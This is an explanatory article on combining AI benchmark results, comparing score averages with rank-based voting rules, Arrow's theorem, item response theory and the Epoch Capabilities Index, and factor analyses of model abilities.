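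## Combining rankings instead of scores

Researchers can avoid deciding how to convert one metric into another by using only the order of the models on each test. Elo ratings, pass rates and response times can all be used to rank models, and subtracting a guessing floor or switching to log-odds doesn't change the ranking. Each test then works like a voter with a ranked ballot. Scholars have studied such ballots since the 18th century in social choice theory, the study of voting rules. However, a ranking is still wrong if the test behind it is faulty, for example if a scoring rule wrongly puts Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B on MMLU.

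### Five rules and four invented models

Here are four invented models. Ash has a tiny lead on MMLU and GSM8K but is far behind on HumanEval:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 72 | 84 | 40 | 65.3 |
| Birch | 71 | 83 | 66 | 73.3 |
| Cedar | 70 | 81 | 65 | 72.0 |
| Elm | 69 | 82 | 64 | 71.7 |

These are the most common ways to combine the three orders:

- **Mean rank** is a model's average position. Ash comes first, first and fourth, for a mean of 2.00. Birch comes second, second and first, for a mean of 1.67.
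- **The Borda count** gives a model one point for every model it beats on every test. Birch gets 7 points, Ash 6, Cedar 3 and Elm 2.
- **Mean win rate** is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. Birch has 78% and Ash 67%.
- **The Condorcet winner** is the model that beats each of the others on a majority of tests. Ash beats all three on MMLU and GSM8K, so Ash is the Condorcet winner.
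- **The Kemeny consensus** is the overall order that contradicts the tests least.

The first three always agree unless there are ties. With $M$ models, $T$ tests and a Borda count of $B$,

$$\text{mean rank} = M - \frac{B}{T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{mean win rate} = \frac{B}{T(M-1)}$$

To find the Kemeny consensus, take a candidate order $\sigma$ and count the pairs of models that each test puts the other way round. If $d(\sigma, \sigma_t)$ is that count for test $t$, the consensus is the order with the smallest total

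$$\sum_{t} d(\sigma, \sigma_t)$$

The order Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm contradicts MMLU on no pairs, GSM8K on one (Elm beats Cedar there) and HumanEval on three (the other three models beat Ash), for a total of 4. Putting Birch ahead of Ash raises the total to 5, and no other order has a total below 4.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Ash |
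| Mean rank, Borda count, mean win rate | Birch | Ash | Cedar | Elm |
| Kemeny consensus | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm |

Ash comes last by average, second by Borda count and first by majority vote between pairs of models. The average includes the full 26 points by which Ash trails Birch on HumanEval. The Borda count uses only Ash's last place there, and the majority vote counts only which model in each pair scored higher on each benchmark.

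Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, argue for the Kemeny consensus. They cite a proof that it is the only rule with three properties. It doesn't depend on the order of the tests, it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and if it ranks A above B on each of two separate groups of tests, it also does so on the two groups combined. However, it can be slow to compute, because four models have 24 possible orders but 20 models have about 2.4 quintillion, and no known method is fast in every case. Colombo and colleagues therefore use the Borda count as an approximation, although the two can pick different winners, as they do here.

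### Cycles

Majority votes can also fail to produce an order at all. Suppose three other models finish like this:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Oak | Pine | Rowan |
| GSM8K | Pine | Rowan | Oak |
| HumanEval | Rowan | Oak | Pine |

Oak beats Pine on MMLU and HumanEval, Pine beats Rowan on MMLU and GSM8K, and Rowan beats Oak on GSM8K and HumanEval. Each model loses to another on two of the three tests, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda count is a three-way tie, and three different orders tie for the Kemeny consensus.

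Such cycles occur in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated each metric in Stanford's HELM results for MMLU as a voter. The metrics include accuracy, how long a model takes and how much it writes. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. By searching sets of three metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

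### New models can reorder old ones

The Borda count always produces an order (possibly with ties), but that order depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose we add a fifth model, Fir, to the first four, with 71.5 on MMLU, 83.5 on GSM8K and 10 on HumanEval. Its average of 55.0 is the lowest of the five, and it scores below Ash on every test.

| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count without Fir | 6 | 7 |
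| Borda count with Fir | 9 | 8 |
| Mean win rate without Fir | 67% | 78% |
| Mean win rate with Fir | 75% | 67% |

Ash gains three points for beating Fir on all three benchmarks. Birch gains only one, because Fir ranks between Ash and Birch on MMLU and GSM8K. Ash therefore overtakes Birch, although neither model has changed. The developer of Ash could cause this deliberately by submitting a slightly worse copy of its own model.

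*Beyond Arrow* gives an example from the high-school world history questions. Among 15 models, Claude 3 Opus came third on average rank across accuracy, speed and brevity, and GPT-3.5 came fifth. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Opus down a place on speed. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Opus fell to fifth. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

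### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has a weakness of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to AI evaluation. With at least three models and at least two tests, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it means for a benchmark |
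|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of test rankings. |
| Social ordering | The result is a consistent ranking, without cycles. |
| Pareto | If every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on which of them does better on each test, and not on any other model. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single test settles the order of every pair by itself. |

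Majority votes between pairs of models can violate social ordering. The Borda count, mean win rate and the Kemeny consensus violate independence. Ranking the models by MMLU alone satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

A shorter, simpler version of the full proof shows where the conflict comes from. It uses three tests and requires the rule to treat all tests alike and all models alike, which is stricter than ruling out a dictator.

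1. By independence, the order of two models can depend only on how the tests split between them. Since all tests count alike, only the numbers matter, such as 2 to 1.
2. Oak, Pine and Rowan split the tests 2 to 1 in every pair. If a 2-to-1 split puts the majority's choice ahead, the result is a cycle. If it puts the minority's choice ahead, the result is the same cycle in reverse.
3. A 2-to-1 split must therefore count as a tie.
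4. Now suppose that Pine beats Rowan on all three tests, while Oak beats both on MMLU and loses to both on the other two. Oak ties with Pine and also with Rowan, so Pine and Rowan should tie as well. But Pine must rank above Rowan, because every test says so.

Arrow showed that dropping the equal treatment of tests doesn't help, because the only rules left are dictatorships.

The theorem implies that any such rule will fail on some possible set of results, but the rule may still work on a particular leaderboard. For example, the votes among Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm contain no cycle, so the majority order is consistent. The theorem also doesn't establish how often failures happen or how much they matter.

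It also doesn't cover averages of scores, because a score carries more information than a rank. The average of Ash's scores is 65.3 whichever other models are in the table, so adding Fir can't change the order of Ash and Birch. Ranking by average can't produce a cycle either. But an average needs comparable units, which is the problem ranks were supposed to avoid. Zhang and Hardt point out that a test with a much wider spread of scores can come close to being a dictator. Min-max rescaling and z-scores even out the spread, but they make each model's average depend on the other models again.

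### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also wanted to know how bad these problems are in practice. They measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is the extent to which the tests disagree about the order of the models. For $n$ tests and $m$ models, they add up each model's ranks and calculate

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\,S}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared distances between these rank totals and their mean. Diversity is 0 if all tests agree and close to 1 if the rankings are random. Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm have rank totals of 6, 5, 9 and 10, so $S = 17$ and the diversity is 0.62. For Oak, Pine and Rowan it is 1.

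Sensitivity is the most that the final ranking can change when someone makes a change that shouldn't matter. For benchmarks that average scores, this change is to replace some of the reference answers with random ones. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the answers on test $j$ stays intact, a score of $s_j$ becomes

$$\alpha_j s_j + (1-\alpha_j)\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the score on random answers. The second term is the same for every model, so it drops out of the comparison, and the noise just shrinks the gaps between models on that test. The authors let $\alpha_j$ fall to about 1% and searched for the mixture of noise levels that disrupted the ranking most. These are three of the seven results:

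| Benchmark | Diversity | Model pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE are older sets of similar language tests. The Open LLM Leaderboard mixed knowledge, maths and common sense, and one of its top 100 models moved about 85 places in the worst case. Across all the benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96.

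For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt tested how much adding weaker models could change the ranking. They ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched the other four-fifths for the selection that most changed their order. The correlation between diversity and the amount of reordering was weaker (0.61), partly because they had to fill in missing scores. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, at least one model moved half of the maximum distance or more.

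One direction of this trade-off is true by definition, because if all tests agree on the order, no choice of weights can change it. In the measurements, disagreement between tests also led to large changes, but these were worst cases. Adding noise to a test has the same effect on the ranking as cutting its weight, and few people would give one test a hundredth of the weight of another. When at least half of each test had to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard dropped from 54% to 13%, which is still a lot for a leaderboard where people compared models by fractions of a point.

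MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are attractive as a set because they test different things, so their combined ranking should be relatively sensitive. Making it stable would require replacing them with three similar tests, which would remove the variety that makes the set attractive.

### When majority votes work

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues study three patterns of results, each of which guarantees that majority votes give a consistent order without cycles and meet Arrow's other conditions.

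Rankings are **single-peaked** if the models can be placed on a line, such as from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. On the questions about human aging, one version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. The second GPT-4 also comes second on accuracy and speed, so it fits in the middle of the line and beats each of the others on two metrics. With three models, the condition means that one of them never comes last, which rules out a cycle because each model in a cycle comes last once.

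Rankings are **group-separable** if any set of models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks all of one group above all of the other. The higher group may differ from metric to metric. Rankings often have this structure when some models are both less accurate and slower than the rest.

Rankings are **distance-restricted** if any two tests disagree on at most one pair of models. The cycle of Oak, Pine and Rowan doesn't meet this condition, because any two of its tests disagree on two pairs.

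The first two conditions also require an odd number of metrics, so that votes between two models can't tie.

The researchers checked 83 sets of models on the 57 MMLU subjects, using every combination of three to six metrics from a list of six. Four of the metrics were variants of exact match, and the other two were running time and output length. Majority votes gave a consistent order in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. In 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics, at least one of the three conditions held on every subject.

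The success rate depends heavily on which metrics vote:

| Metrics | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two versions of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The first two rows are not very impressive because versions of exact match differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. They nearly always agree, and two that agree can outvote anything else. The last row is more useful because it contains a real conflict of aims, and votes fail about one time in five there. Most of the model sets were also small, and the conditions held less often in larger ones.

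One can treat MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as three voters and check the SMoRA results by hand, though none of the work above tested these three together in this way. With pass@10 for HumanEval, the majority votes among the eight methods contain no cycle, and SMoRA beats each of the other seven.

If a cycle appears, *Beyond Arrow* recommends checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, a researcher can report the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, then choose among them by what matters most for the application. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems, 40 had a consistent order and another 21 had a clear winner. In 18 of the remaining 19, the method produced a shortlist.

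### Old leaderboards under new rules

Colombo and colleagues applied the Borda count to three leaderboards that ranked systems by average score. The top system stayed the same on all three. The correlation between the old and new orders (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME, a set of multilingual tests. One system on XTREME fell from third place to sixth. When they used only some of the tests, the Borda order was also closer to its final form than the order based on averages was.

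They found much larger differences when they ranked systems on each item and then combined those rankings. On eight of nine datasets of generated text, averaging and two versions of the Borda count each ranked a different system first.

In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tests, Colombo and colleagues reversed the true order of the systems on some of the tests. Averaging scores put more than three-quarters of the pairs of systems in the wrong order once two to five tests were reversed, depending on how much the systems differed. Their two-stage Borda method did so only once ten or eleven were reversed. The comparison put averaging at a disadvantage, because scores on the reversed tests could be more spread out than scores on the others.

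Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) tried eight voting rules in *Vote'n'Rank*. Ranking by average score put the human baseline 15th on GLUE, behind AI systems. Plurality, which counts only first places, put humans second because they were still the best on several tests. On SuperGLUE, it put them first. GLUE was by then a common example of a benchmark that AI had beaten, but that conclusion depended partly on averaging scores.

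Rofin and colleagues also measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems from GLUE and added the rest one at a time. Over 50 runs, the order never changed under averaging. It changed about 8.0 times per run under the Borda count and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the majority votes it won minus those it lost.

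Voting rules still need weights. On SuperGLUE, 10 of the 22 systems could be the Condorcet winner under some choice of weights. Overlapping columns also affect the ranking. When Rofin and colleagues added measures of efficiency and fairness to GLUE, small and fast models moved up under the Borda count, largely because each task came with four measures of efficiency. In the SMoRA table, MMLU questions would similarly get three of the six votes. But using mean rank over those six columns only swaps MoE-Soft and MoSLoRA in third and fourth place and leaves the other six methods where they are.

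### HELM's switch back to averages

The best-known user of mean win rate was Stanford's HELM. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) explained the choice for a version with nine kinds of test, including GSM8K and five MMLU subjects. Some tests used exact match, others used F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and translation used BLEU, which compares short sequences of words with a reference. A win rate makes sense whatever the units are. *HELM Lite* granted that an average is easy to understand but called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically".

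Liang and colleagues also pointed out a disadvantage of win rates, which can't be interpreted without knowing which models were compared. A model with an 80% win rate on a leaderboard of weak models might get 30% on a leaderboard of stronger ones.

Stanford's later leaderboards went back to averages. HELM Capabilities made the change in 2025. According to Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, its developers objected that win rates depend on the set of models and react too strongly to small differences in scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores. It combines seven tests, and its best open model averages 0.786. (HELM's development has since slowed. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says that it has no fixed release schedule and that its maintainers can no longer support research collaborations.)

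### Small gaps and large gaps

The main objection to ranks is that they treat a gap of 0.1 points like a gap of 30. The SMoRA table has a clear case. In a vote by MMLU, GSM8K and pass@10, MoE-Soft beats LoRA-64 by two tests to one:

| Test | MoE-Soft | LoRA-64 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.52 | 41.45 | +0.07 |
| GSM8K | 28.89 | 34.80 | −5.91 |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 30.97 | 29.88 | +1.09 |

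The lead on MMLU is about ten questions out of 14,042, and the lead on HumanEval is less than two problems. Both are well within sampling error, but combining rankings lets them outweigh the only substantial difference in the table. On average scores, LoRA-64 leads by 1.6 points.

Saturated tests make this worse, because the order of the best models on them is mostly due to chance but counts as much as the order on any other test.

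One remedy is to treat small gaps as ties, but this can make the results inconsistent. If gaps under half a point count as ties, a model scoring 42.0 ties with one scoring 41.6, which ties with one scoring 41.2, yet the first beats the third. Another is to recompute the ranking on resampled questions. *Beyond Arrow* did this for accuracy, time and length in the cases with a consistent order. The winning model still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, and the whole order stayed the same in 75.6%.

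Ignoring the size of a gap can also be an advantage, because a huge gain on a few tests can't put a model in first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculated how many MMLU subjects a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that the model then scores 100% on those subjects and its other scores stay the same. The typical model needed 16 of the 57 subjects under an average, 29 under majority votes and 44.5 under mean win rate. The calculation leaves out the other trick, adding weak copies of one's own model, which works against win rates but not against averages.

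The best method therefore depends on what the columns measure. Accuracy, seconds and bytes have no common unit, so a majority vote is a reasonable way to combine them if it produces no cycle. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval share a percentage scale. A point doesn't mean quite the same thing on each, but hardly anyone would say that Ash's one-point leads on MMLU and GSM8K make up for trailing Birch by 26 points on HumanEval. For these three tests, an average with sensible weights usually loses less information than a ranking does.

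Reporting both the score-based and the rank-based result takes almost no extra work. Sassella and colleagues combined their results both ways, and their Italian model ranked above the four other Italian models and below GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B each time. If the two methods had disagreed, readers would have known to look at the separate tests before trusting either order.

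## Estimating one underlying ability from many tests

Averaging or ranking normally requires a score from every model on every test, but real collections of results have large gaps. Researchers stop running a test once it is saturated, and few go back to run its replacement on older models. Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different papers. They solve it with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The ability is latent, which means nobody observes it directly and the statistical model has to infer it from the scores.

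### From ability to expected score

IRT connects ability and difficulty with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{slope}\,\times\,(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score changes around that point. The curve can describe a whole benchmark or a single question. For a single question, the expected score is the chance of a right answer.

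The research group Epoch AI applies the logistic formula to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. On WeirdML the exponent is −0.08 × 4.6 = −0.368, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI it is −0.21 × 4.6 = −0.966, which gives 72%.

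| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

To get the last row, solve the equation for ability, where $s$ is the score as a fraction:

$$\text{ability} = \text{difficulty} + \frac{1}{\text{slope}}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

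The logarithm is the log-odds of the score, which rises from −1.39 at 20% to 1.39 at 80%. Moving between those scores therefore requires an increase in ability of 2.77 divided by the slope.

A steep benchmark separates models better when their abilities are close to its difficulty, and worse when they are far from it. Two models with abilities of 180 and 190 would score 99.9% and 99.99% on ARC-AGI, a difference no real test could detect, but 94% and 97% on WeirdML.

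### Linking models that never took the same test

Here are three invented models and two tests, both with a slope of 0.1. The old model and the new model have no test in common, but a third model took both tests:

| | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken |
| Middle model | 80% | 30% |
| New model | not taken | 70% |

1. On the older test, the log-odds are 0 for the old model and 1.39 for the middle one. Dividing the difference by the slope puts the middle model 13.9 points ahead.
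2. On the newer test, the log-odds are −0.85 for the middle model and 0.85 for the new one, which puts the new model another 16.9 points ahead.
3. The new model is therefore 30.8 points above the old one. The curve also fills in the missing scores, predicting 96% for the new model on the older test and 10% for the old model on the newer test.

The comparison depends on the middle model. If it had scored 76% on the older test instead of 80%, the estimated gap between the old and new models would shrink by 2.3 points, even though their own scores had not changed. Real data have many such links between tests, so one odd score does less harm and a program can also estimate the slopes.

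### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to many benchmarks, 39 as of late 2025. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, benchmark developers and, mostly for older tests, AI companies' reports. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. Scores have to lie between 0 and 1, so ECI can't include Elo ratings like those in the Artificial Analysis index.

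Epoch AI now fits the curve with Bayesian statistics. It starts with wide ranges of possible values for every ability, difficulty and slope, then gives more weight to combinations that fit the observed scores well. This produces a distribution of plausible abilities for each model. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The program also has to know how far a score may stray from the curve by chance. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the noise of benchmark $b$, the standard deviation is

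$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

On a benchmark with $\sigma_b = 0.1$, this is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%.

A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The fit then uses its other scores too. (The FAQ still gives an older rule, under which any four scores were enough.) Scores near 0 or 1 give little information about a model's position on the scale, because the curve is almost flat there. SMoRA couldn't get an ECI from its published results, because they cover only three benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval). Wang and colleagues' multi-agent system scored above 0.9 on all three, so none of those scores would count towards the four.

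The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no interval only because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Equal gains do mean equal changes in log-odds, but that follows from the choice of curve. The ECI therefore doesn't provide the interval scale of capability that Lewis found missing. A model's ECI can also change when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks, even if the model has no new results.

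### How well one number predicts the scores

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. This first version of the method looked for the single set of values with the smallest squared errors instead of a range of plausible values.

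One ability per model reproduced most of the differences in scores. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Because the fit used these same scores, the figures measure how well one number per model summarises them, but not how well it would predict new scores.

The ability estimates also agree fairly well with METR's time horizons. The paper fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and the line had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the rest. The median $R^2$ for the same exercise was 0.62 across the benchmarks with enough data.

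The fit doesn't use release dates, but the ability of the best models rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper also estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability fell about sixfold a year. It estimates the effect of extra computing power from three families of Llama models and attributes the remaining progress to better methods. The estimates from the three families differed widely, and the plausible range for the yearly reduction runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

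Some models did consistently better or worse on certain tests than their estimated ability implied. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A single number can't represent these differences, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its field.

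### Choices that remain

Latent-ability models don't need weights chosen by hand, but the choice of benchmarks weights the score in much the same way. If the collection has ten coding tests and two vision tests, the estimated ability will mostly describe coding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though it adds no new questions. Entering HumanEval twice, as pass@1 and pass@10, would have a similar effect.

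The shape of the curve is another choice. The basic version runs from 0% to 100%, so it ignores lucky guesses and wrong reference answers. A curve with a guessing floor $f$ and a ceiling $c$ allows for both:

$$\text{expected score} = f + \frac{c-f}{1+e^{-\text{slope}\,\times\,(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

Someone then has to supply $f$ and $c$ or estimate them from limited data. The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when all its scores are close to zero, because such scores fit a very hard test about as well as a moderately hard one. According to the paper, this may have led it to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

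### Why scores tend to rise together

A single ability can summarise many tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI checked this by calculating the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set of 15 or 17 (its page gives both figures), and found a median correlation of 0.73.

The page also gives conflicting figures for how much the subject matters. It first gives a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A later passage swaps the two figures. The first version is almost certainly right, because the page describes correlations as "nearly as high" across categories as within them.

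The range of models compared has a large effect on these correlations. GPT-2 scores lower than a 2025 model on nearly any test, so including both produces a high correlation between tests even if they have little else in common. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, while Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its results can differ more from those of other tests.

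Principal component analysis summarises all the correlations at once. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible. This sum is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If $k$ tests all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

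If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance in their standardized scores. It would still explain 20% if the five tests were uncorrelated, and 50% if there were only two uncorrelated tests, so the percentage means little unless the number of tests is also reported.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures about half the variance in the data behind the ECI, which is a lot for so many benchmarks. All the main weights are positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component is close to an ordinary average. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023, which excludes MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. It filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the data look a little more orderly than they are.

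### "Claudiness"

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis has positive weights on agentic tests, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard maths. The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component is small and only borderline significant compared with random data, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents and matches the errors that the single-ability fit made on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench.

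Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of task, so improving it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

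AI has produced both narrow and more general systems. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models trained only to predict text beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this explanation, although such training might improve performance on other tasks too.

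Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because they depend on one underlying ability, or because developers work on many kinds of task at once. A good test would be an unusual benchmark for which nobody had trained a model. If scores on it still followed the first component, that would favour the explanation based on underlying ability. This is difficult for outsiders to test because they don't know what is in the training data. The answer matters for forecasting, since if the pattern only reflects developers' choices, progress on each kind of task would stop once they stopped paying for it.

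### One factor or three

Factor analysis, a related method, separates what tests have in common from what is specific to each. Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied it to 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They found one general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of human intelligence. They also estimated that this factor accounts for 94% of the variance in a total score over their tests. This suggests that averaging benchmarks can measure general ability well, at least when the models differ as widely as those in their sample.

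Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. GSM8K belonged mainly to reasoning. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and the correlation between language modelling and reasoning was 0.22. Larger models tended to score higher on all three factors.

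These results conflict less than they seem to. In a principal component analysis of those three correlations, the first component explains about 60% of the variance, so a general factor can exist on top of three narrower ones. How many factors a researcher reports depends partly on whether they want a short summary or a detailed one.

The ADeLe Team, which developed a system for rating what test questions demand, attributes most of the disagreement to the choice of models and tests. Factor analysis can find only abilities on which the models differ, so it misses any skill that all the models in a sample have or all of them lack. New generations of models can therefore change the number of factors, which happens much less in human populations. A narrow set of tests will also miss abilities that none of them require.

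The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a question requires, and measures how models do at each level. It could use these profiles to predict which questions from unfamiliar tasks a model would get right. Across 15 models, the predictions ranked a question the model solved above one it failed 73% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the 18 abilities come from human experts, so the results still depend on a choice of what to measure.

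*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) is the only study of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval together, and it also includes MATH and the science test GPQA Diamond. For the 19 models with scores on all five, the first component captured 90% of the variance. Much of this came from newer models being better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test, the share fell to 77%, so a general factor remains among models of the same age.

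The adjusted scores also show some grouping. GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at only 0.47. MMLU correlated about equally with all the others, at 0.76 to 0.79. Of the three tests being combined, GSM8K and HumanEval therefore correlate more strongly with each other than either does with MMLU.

Krakauer's evidence for growing specialisation is weaker. After subtracting the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. But the five tests have almost equal weights in that component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −0.25. Krakauer reports −0.24, so the method itself produces the negative average.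 Krakauer also found that the first component's share on four tests fell from 92% to 64% as reasoning models arrived, but the 64% figure comes from only four models.

### People on the same scale

If scores depend on a single ability, the curve predicts that a model with more of it will score higher on every test. Comparisons between people and models break this rule. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

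A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore gives each test-taker four abilities and adds nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. The expected score becomes

$$f + \frac{1-f}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)}}$$

where each $\theta$ is an ability, each $a$ is how much the test draws on it, $d$ is the difficulty and $f$ is the guessing floor. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. After looking at which tests drew most on each ability, the researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

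In August 2026, the best models were above every human level on the scientific axis. They were probably above the average person but below experts on fluid intelligence, and about level with a skilled generalist on agentic work. The fourth axis is not very informative about current models, because hardly anyone has run its old tests on them.

Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one, but the data were barely enough to identify them. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the same program found different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. The evidence for more than one axis is therefore stronger than the evidence for these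 particular four.

### Working with individual questions

The ECI uses one score per benchmark. IRT can learn more from the answers to individual questions, since questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Hofmann and colleagues used this in a method called Fluid Benchmarking. They fitted the curve to the answers of 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and then chose questions for each new model as the test went along. The information in a question is

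$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $a$ is its slope and $p$ is the model's chance of getting it right. A question with $p=0.5$ provides about as much information as five questions of the same slope with $p=0.95$. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and asks the most informative question left.

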